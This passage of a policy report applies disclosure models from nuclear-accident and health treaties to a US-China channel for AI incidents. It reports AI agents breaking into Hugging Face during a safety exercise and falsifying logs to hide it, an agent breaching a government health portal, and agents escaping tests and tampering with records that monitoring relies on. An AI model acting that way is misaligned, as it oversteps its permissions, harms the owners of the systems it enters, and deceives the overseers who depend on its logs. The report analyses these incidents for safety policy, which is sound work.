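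A duty to report contained accidents would probably have achieved little unless the convention had also included inspections. But although a contained accident sends no fallout abroad, it may be the first sign of a fault in a type of reactor that other countries also run, and without a duty to report it, they may not find out. Also, when a state reports nothing, the others can infer only that it has had no accident whose fallout it expected to cross a border.

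The state that had the accident is also the first to judge whether it must notify the other, often in the early hours when it knows least. A government as misinformed as the Politburo was just after Chernobyl could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

The convention does a little to raise q. A state that has no nuclear activities and borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. The convention does less to lower D. A state can give the details of an accident in confidence, but the IAEA must pass the notification to all member states at once. State A therefore can't use the IAEA to warn one neighbour quietly, and its critics at home are likely to hear about the accident too. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both when it joins.

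### Outbreaks and the 24-hour clock

The International Health Regulations address the problem in the outbreak models, where sanctions deter countries from reporting disease, and cover it more fully than either nuclear agreement. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text with the latest changes. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page, the amended version took effect on 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 member countries. It does not apply to the United States, which formally rejected the amendments in July 2025 (RNZ, 2025).

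A country must always report four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. It must also report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of spreading abroad, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. The prospect of such restrictions is a country's main reason to keep quiet, but under the last criterion it counts towards the duty to report. One sign of this risk is that foreign officials or journalists have started asking questions.

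A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. This deadline protects h, because help and precautions are worth more when notice comes early. Countries must also be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so they have about three days in all. The government in the first section wanted to wait that long in case its alarm was false, so the rule leaves time for an honest check. But because the 24 hours start after the assessment, not at the first case, a country can also gain time by assessing slowly.

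The Regulations' commitments to help are mostly weak. WHO must offer to collaborate and can send experts if the country agrees, and other states assist "to the extent possible". Once WHO has declared an international emergency, the 2024 amendments require it to ease access to medicines, vaccines and other health products according to need. Reporting early does not strengthen a country's claim, so the new clause does less to reward reporting than the meningitis vaccine scheme did.

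**Unofficial reports and q.** WHO can act on reports from other sources, such as the press. It must first ask the country concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. Other countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find infected travellers or goods that point to a risk elsewhere. If the country concerned turns down WHO's offer to collaborate and the danger is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states under the amended text, where the old text used "may".

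The change to "should" could affect whether A reports. Suppose unofficial reports reach WHO in 60% of hidden outbreaks. If WHO passed on half of them, q would be 0.30. If it passed on 90%, q would be 0.54, just above the 0.53 at which A started to report. The real increase in q is probably smaller, because WHO still has to take the country's views into account and "should" is weaker than "must".

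**Limits on trade measures and D.** A country may restrict travel or trade more than WHO recommends, but it must have scientific grounds and must not choose a measure harsher than a reasonably available alternative. If it turns away travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, unless WHO recommended the measure. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't make it do so.

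Suppose these limits would cut the loss from sanctions from 25 to 15 if trading partners respected them. A country that expected help worth 20, as in the outbreak model, would report only if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that partners would respect the limits. A rival can avoid the limits more easily than an ordinary trading partner can. The Regulations exclude "law enforcement or security measures" from their definition of a health measure, so as worded, the limits don't apply to a restriction that B imposes in the name of security.

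Confidentiality also lowers D. Unless the reporting country agrees, WHO may not make its report generally available to other states until the outbreak meets one of several conditions, such as confirmed spread abroad or control measures that are unlikely to work. A country that reports a small outbreak early may therefore get help with little publicity. In a serious outbreak, when sanctions would hurt most, the protection soon ends. The rule covers information a country volunteers but does not list information it provides only after WHO asks, which makes it one of the few provisions in the three agreements that treat a country better for disclosing an outbreak than for having it discovered.

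### The three agreements compared

| | 1971 US-Soviet agreement | 1986 nuclear accident convention | Health Regulations as amended in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible detonation, or strange signals on warning systems, with a risk of nuclear war; planned launches towards the other side | Release that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety | Four listed diseases, or a yes to two of four questions |
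| Evidence required | None specified | Cause, size of release, weather and monitoring data, as far as available | Laboratory results, case numbers and source, where possible |
| Independent detection | None beyond each side's own warning systems | IAEA advice on monitoring for some neighbours | Press and other unofficial reports; reports from other countries |
| Penalty for concealment | None | None; court or arbitration unless a state opts out | None; arbitration only by consent |
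| Protection of the reporter | None | Details can be confidential, but not the accident itself | Confidentiality at first; limits on health-related trade measures |

As the penalty row shows, the agreements contain almost no penalties. The amended Health Regulations even require their new implementation committee to work in a "non-punitive" way. The penalty F therefore has to come from outside the agreements, through lost trust or the anger of other governments, although a written duty may make it easier for those governments to agree that a state did wrong.

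A treaty's terms can't show whether it changed how states behaved. Governments tend to accept duties they expect to be easy to meet, so a state that complies might have done the same without a treaty. As with the meningitis reports, a lack of warnings may also mean either that there was nothing to report or that a state hid something.

A treaty could easily get the credit for the Soviet Union's disclosure of a submarine accident in October 1986. On 3 October a fire broke out on K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles, a few hundred miles from Bermuda. The Soviet government informed Washington at once, according to the National Security Archive (2016). In a message that arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the fire, Gorbachev assured the US that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or contamination (*News In Brief*, The Christian Science Monitor).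 The White House praised the quick notice and offered help.

Neither nuclear agreement clearly required that message. The 1971 agreement requires notification of a possible detonation, which Moscow had ruled out. The 1986 convention came into force only on 27 October, after the fire, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Even if it had been in force, an accident without contamination would have fallen under its voluntary clause. If the fire had happened a month later, the warning could easily have been mistaken for an early success of the convention.

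Other explanations for Moscow's message about the submarine K-219 fit better. Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, wrote, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The National Security Archive agrees, and adds that both leaders were preparing for a summit they considered a top priority. Moscow may also have disclosed the accident because it could hardly expect the US Navy to miss a burning submarine so close to the American coast. But disclosure also carried a risk. According to The National Interest's *‘Sir, We Just Dumped Our Nuclear Weapons’*, the Politburo worried that the Americans would try to raise K-219 for its secrets, as the CIA had tried to do with another sunken Soviet submarine in 1974.

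To separate a treaty's effect from motives like these, researchers would need a comparison like the one the meningitis study made with measles. Serious accidents between rivals are so rare that researchers may never have enough cases to make one.

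## What do the models imply for a channel between rivals for AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but little about it is public. The White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is just as short and uses the term AI. Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

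A few days earlier, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials for AI incidents that "could threaten national security", according to ABC News' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on computer chips. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If he meant the sender's own models, the channel is for self-reporting, and the sender would face the same choice as state A.

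Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but the account in Global Times (2026) gives no details of the channel. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 2 December the two governments were exchanging new export controls and business warnings, and neither appears to have published anything more about the channel.

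The trigger, the staffing and the duties after an alert therefore remain undefined, at least in public. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end. At the two governments' 2024 AI talks in Geneva, diplomats led the Chinese side with support from technical ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The arrangement did not last beyond the next change of American administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how it was staffed.

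### Two incidents that look like attacks

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. They did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If the false logs had gone unnoticed, OpenAI and any government that relied on it for news might have learned of the attack late or not at all. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

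Hundreds of AI agents that break into computers together and falsify the logs look to the owner like the work of a hostile intelligence service. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

No published model appears to treat the disclosure of AI accidents between rival states directly. The closest work covers technology races, the disclosure of software flaws, and simulated crises in which language models play the leaders. Advice for the channel therefore has to come from models built for other purposes, and its reliability depends on how closely the situations they describe resemble AI accident disclosure between rivals.

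### What should trigger a notice?

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one state notifies the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

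The disclosure threshold is an argument for Triolo's trigger. For example, the extra penalty for concealment, F, might be 5 when A had no duty to report and 8 when it had one.

| Event | Detection probability, q | D | h | Threshold without a duty | Threshold with a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a hospital in B | 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| An agent breaks into a website in B | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
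| An agent escapes a test but stays inside the company | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

A reports the first event and hides the third whether or not it has a duty to report. The duty changes A's choice only for the second event. This assumes that other governments, or B itself, would treat breaking a promise to report as worse than staying silent without having made one.

The wording matters too. A government that reports an incident because it "could threaten national security" comes close to admitting that it endangered its rival, which probably raises D. Unauthorised access is a plainer fact to report, and B's engineers can often check it.

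A trigger modelled on the 1986 nuclear convention, which requires notice only to states that an accident may affect, would arguably have missed both incidents. The agents broke into an American company and an Australian government portal, so Washington could have reasoned that China was not involved. But the next agents with the same fault might reach Chinese computers. The convention left the same gap for contained reactor accidents.

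A list of reportable events would also miss incidents that nobody foresaw. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, whereas developers of the most advanced AI cannot. A few general questions, like those in the International Health Regulations, would cover more unforeseen incidents, but they would also give a reluctant government more room to decide that an incident did not count.

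A has more reason to disclose an accident when B might mistake it for an attack. Suppose that if B finds unexplained agents in its power grid, it has a 10% chance of retaliating, at a loss to A of 200. If A explains first, the chance is 1%. A's expected loss is then 35q if it hides the intrusion and 10 if it explains, so the threshold for q falls from 0.53 to 0.29. If B only half believes the explanation and the chance of retaliation is 4%, the threshold is 0.46. However, explaining also tells B about an intrusion it might never have noticed.

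The channel should therefore carry questions as well as admissions, like the duty in the 1971 agreement to report strange signals on a warning system. When B asks whether certain agents are A's, A has a reason to investigate, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse for silence. This follows from Dye's model, in which the surer B is that A knows something, the less A can hide by staying silent.

A channel only helps if A's government can find out about incidents at its own companies. Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. But companies, like governments, weigh what they lose by reporting against what they risk by hiding. Suppose a company loses 4 by reporting an incident to its own government and 10 if it is caught hiding one, and the chance of being caught is 50%. Hiding loses it 5 on average, so it reports.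 Now suppose the government passes on whatever it learns to the rival state, and the company loses another 3 whether it reported the incident or was caught hiding it. It then loses 7 by reporting and 6.5 on average by hiding, so it hides the incident. A channel between rivals could therefore reduce reporting at home, unless the government keeps the company's name and methods out of its notices to the other state.

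### Who should hear the notice, and how much should it say?

Farrell and Gibbons's model supports private notice when critics at home would punish the sender for candour, because the rival then has more reason to believe a confidential message than a press conference. This works only if the news stays private, but the victim of an intrusion may publish it first.

Keeping the channel private also weakens the penalty for concealment, because much of that penalty has to come from other governments, and they can't condemn A for breaking a duty they don't know about. Those governments would not learn about dangers to themselves either. Australia, for example, would not have heard about its own portal through a confidential line between Washington and Beijing.

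Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff run the channel, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. Repeated-game models support this, because officials who expect to stay in their posts value future warnings more than leaders who may soon leave office. A technical office might also survive a change of government better than the Geneva arrangement did. But it cannot promise that its country's leaders will refrain from sanctions, and some messages are too urgent to go through it first. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

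Deciding how much detail to include is harder, because the detail that makes a warning credible and useful also reveals what A's technology can do. Suppose B's precautions are worth 6 to A, and B is more likely to take them the more it learns. The table leaves out D, on the assumption that the blame is the same in each case.

| What the notice contains | Chance that B acts | Value to A of B's precautions | Value of secrets lost | Net |
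|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An agent has escaped" | 30% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| The internet addresses it uses and the traces it leaves | 80% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| A full account of how it works and how it got out | 95% | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The middle option is best here. If the secrets were worth more than three times as much to A, the bare notice would be best, and B would usually ignore it.

American leaders may well value their secrets that highly. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that earlier that month, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, a charge that China called groundless.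 American officials would probably suspect that any request for technical detail was an attempt to copy American technology. China might be wary because a detailed report could show how close it had come to catching up. The race models disagree about whether that news would make the country in the lead more careful or less.

A could also send its notice in stages, sharing the addresses and traces within hours but waiting until it has repaired its own systems to describe the flaw that let the agents through. The delay protects A but leaves B's computers exposed to the flaw. The models of software flaws suggest that it should be short, because attackers now need only hours to work out a flaw from its repair.

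Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in The Straits Times, wants the two sides to agree on points of contact, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents. Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk suggests that the classification should have few grades. With the moderate bias in the earlier example, A could credibly use only two grades of severity, so B would learn no more from a scale with five. A finer scale could work if the grades depended on facts that B can check, such as how many of its computers the agents reached.

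### What would count as evidence?

Shared logs were the most promising way for a state to prove a clean record. But the scheme assumed that nobody could falsify entries as the system recorded them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. If agents falsify entries before the system computes the code it sends to B, the code will match a false log, and A may believe the log too.

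Suppose accidents happen in 10 months out of 100, and in 3 of those months the AI agents successfully falsify the record. State A honestly reports the other 7 and shows clean logs for 93 months, so after seeing a clean log, State B should still put the chance of an accident that month at about 3%. With an ordinary industrial accident, which can't tamper with the logs, that chance could be zero. A log would be stronger evidence if it were kept on a machine the agents could not reach, but agents capable of a serious escape are also the most likely to reach it.

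After an intrusion, A can offer better evidence than a log by stopping the agents while B watches. This is a costly signal, like destroying one's own stray missile under the 1971 agreement, because an attacker would not want to give up a working intrusion. However, A may be unable to stop agents that have copied themselves onto other people's computers, and a spy that has already taken what it came for gives up little by leaving.

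### Can B see too much?

In the inspection models, concealment falls when B can find hidden accidents more easily or when they are more likely to be discovered without inspection. When AI agents break into other people's computers, the victims may notice. Penalties for concealment should therefore work better for these incidents than for escapes inside a company's own network, although victims may not learn whose agents were responsible.

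B could go further and ask to see whatever A's own monitoring finds. But in the outbreak models, a country may stop looking for problems if it cannot hide the results. Suppose A has ten accidents. Thorough monitoring catches nine of them, and the minimum monitoring A needs for other purposes catches five. Each catch prevents damage worth 6 to A. Each one B hears about also brings A sanctions that do 10 in damage and help worth 2, a net loss of 8. An uncaught accident does B 30 in damage, one that A catches and hides does 8, and one that A catches and reports does 2. B gains 4 from a full round of sanctions and 2 from half of one.

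| | A's monitoring | Accidents B hears about | Accidents nobody catches | B's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B sees nothing | Thorough | 0 | 1 | 102 |
| B sees what A finds | Minimal | 5 | 5 | 140 |
| B sees what A finds and halves its sanctions | Thorough | 9 | 1 | 30 |

In the second row, each extra accident A catches would save it 6 but lose it 8, so A stops looking. B learns about more accidents than in the first row but is worse off, because the most damaging ones now go unnoticed. Access to A's monitoring helps B only if B also responds more gently to the accidents it sees. This result depends on A being free to choose how hard it looks. If B could verify that A kept up thorough monitoring, B would not need to be lenient.

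### What should happen after a notice?

Halving the sanctions on a state that confesses was also among the changes that most lowered the disclosure threshold. In the repeated game, B could keep a promise of restraint because A would see any sanctions and stop reporting. That assumes A can tell which sanctions are a response to its report. On 16 November, according to Global Times, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. If China had reported an accident on 10 November, it could not have known whether the new rule was a punishment.

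The two governments could agree that neither will cite a notice as grounds for a restriction. This would be hard to enforce, since B can always find other grounds, but an open breach would be recognisable. Keeping chip controls out of the talks also separates the channel from that dispute, but it prevents either side from offering relief from the controls in return for candour.

Rivals can promise help more easily than restraint. After an escape, B's engineers can see which of B's computers the agents have reached, but A's engineers can't. A duty to send A this information within a day would take B little effort and would help A find the source and stop the spread. In the earlier table, raising h from 2 to 6 halved the disclosure threshold. As with the meningitis vaccine, a standing promise would probably matter more than an offer made after the accident. B would have to reveal which of its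 systems had been penetrated, so governments might limit the duty to civilian networks.

Penalties for concealment are difficult here because the government may not be the one hiding the incident. Suppose companies tell A's government about five of their ten incidents, and A passes on all five. If journalists and victims expose two of the others, it will look to B as if A hid them, even though A reported every incident it knew about. If B ended the exchange, it would lose A's reports and punish A for not disclosing incidents it was never told about. But if B excuses every government that claims ignorance, A has a reason not to question its companies closely.

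B could instead judge A by whether A has a working rule that makes companies report, and punish a breach with a limited suspension, as in Green and Porter's model. B would need to see how the rule works, which may be difficult because enforcement may not be public even though the law is. In Park's model, a neutral body with access to both sides' evidence would make the decision, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that.

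### Are drills and minor reports worth the trouble?

The models assume that B hears A's message, but in a real crisis it may not get through. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Unannounced test calls would show whether anyone answers, while revealing almost nothing about either side's technology. They cannot show whether a government would want to answer in a crisis, when it might prefer to keep its options open.

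Reports of minor incidents could do more, because they make the exchange valuable even in years without a serious accident. In the earlier example, a clean year raised B's confidence in A from 50% to 90%, but only because B had a 20% chance of discovering each hidden incident. If all the incidents happen inside A's laboratories and B's chance of discovering each one is only 2%, a clean year raises B's confidence to just 55%. The reports should therefore include incidents that outsiders sometimes notice, such as agents that touch other people's websites without doing damage.

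The number of incidents a state reports can reveal how much testing it does. A state that reports forty minor incidents in a year is probably testing more agents than one that reports four, unless it is more honest or more careless. Giving the number as a broad range would hide some of this, but would also make it harder to notice when A's reports dwindled.

The rivals could start by discussing incidents that are already public, which would do them little further harm. Experts interviewed by VOA thought an initial exchange of information about recent incidents could show that both sides were serious. The United States has already taken the blame for the Hugging Face attack, so telling China more about it would add little to D. For the same reason, the exchange would be weak evidence of whether Washington would report an incident that nobody else knew about.

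Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. This fits the repeated-game models, in which an exchange lasts only if each side expects to lose something if it ends.

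### Does rivalry leave room for more than a hotline?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the alert system is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. He expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage whatever the diplomats agree.

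Chinese scholars have answered that cooperation can begin without trust. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Sun makes a similar case for the alert system, which he says requires only that the two sides acknowledge some shared vulnerabilities.

The models partly support both sides. If B might mistake A's agents for an attack, A gains by explaining even to a hostile B, so a hotline alone can work without much trust, provided that B answers and finds the explanation plausible. This supports Sun. If A's engineers contain an escape before anyone else notices, a hotline alone changes nothing, because A has no reason to call and little fear of discovery. Getting A to report such escapes would take some mix of restraint, outside detection and domestic reporting rules, and McGuire's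 doubts apply to all three.

McGuire says the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but says its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.
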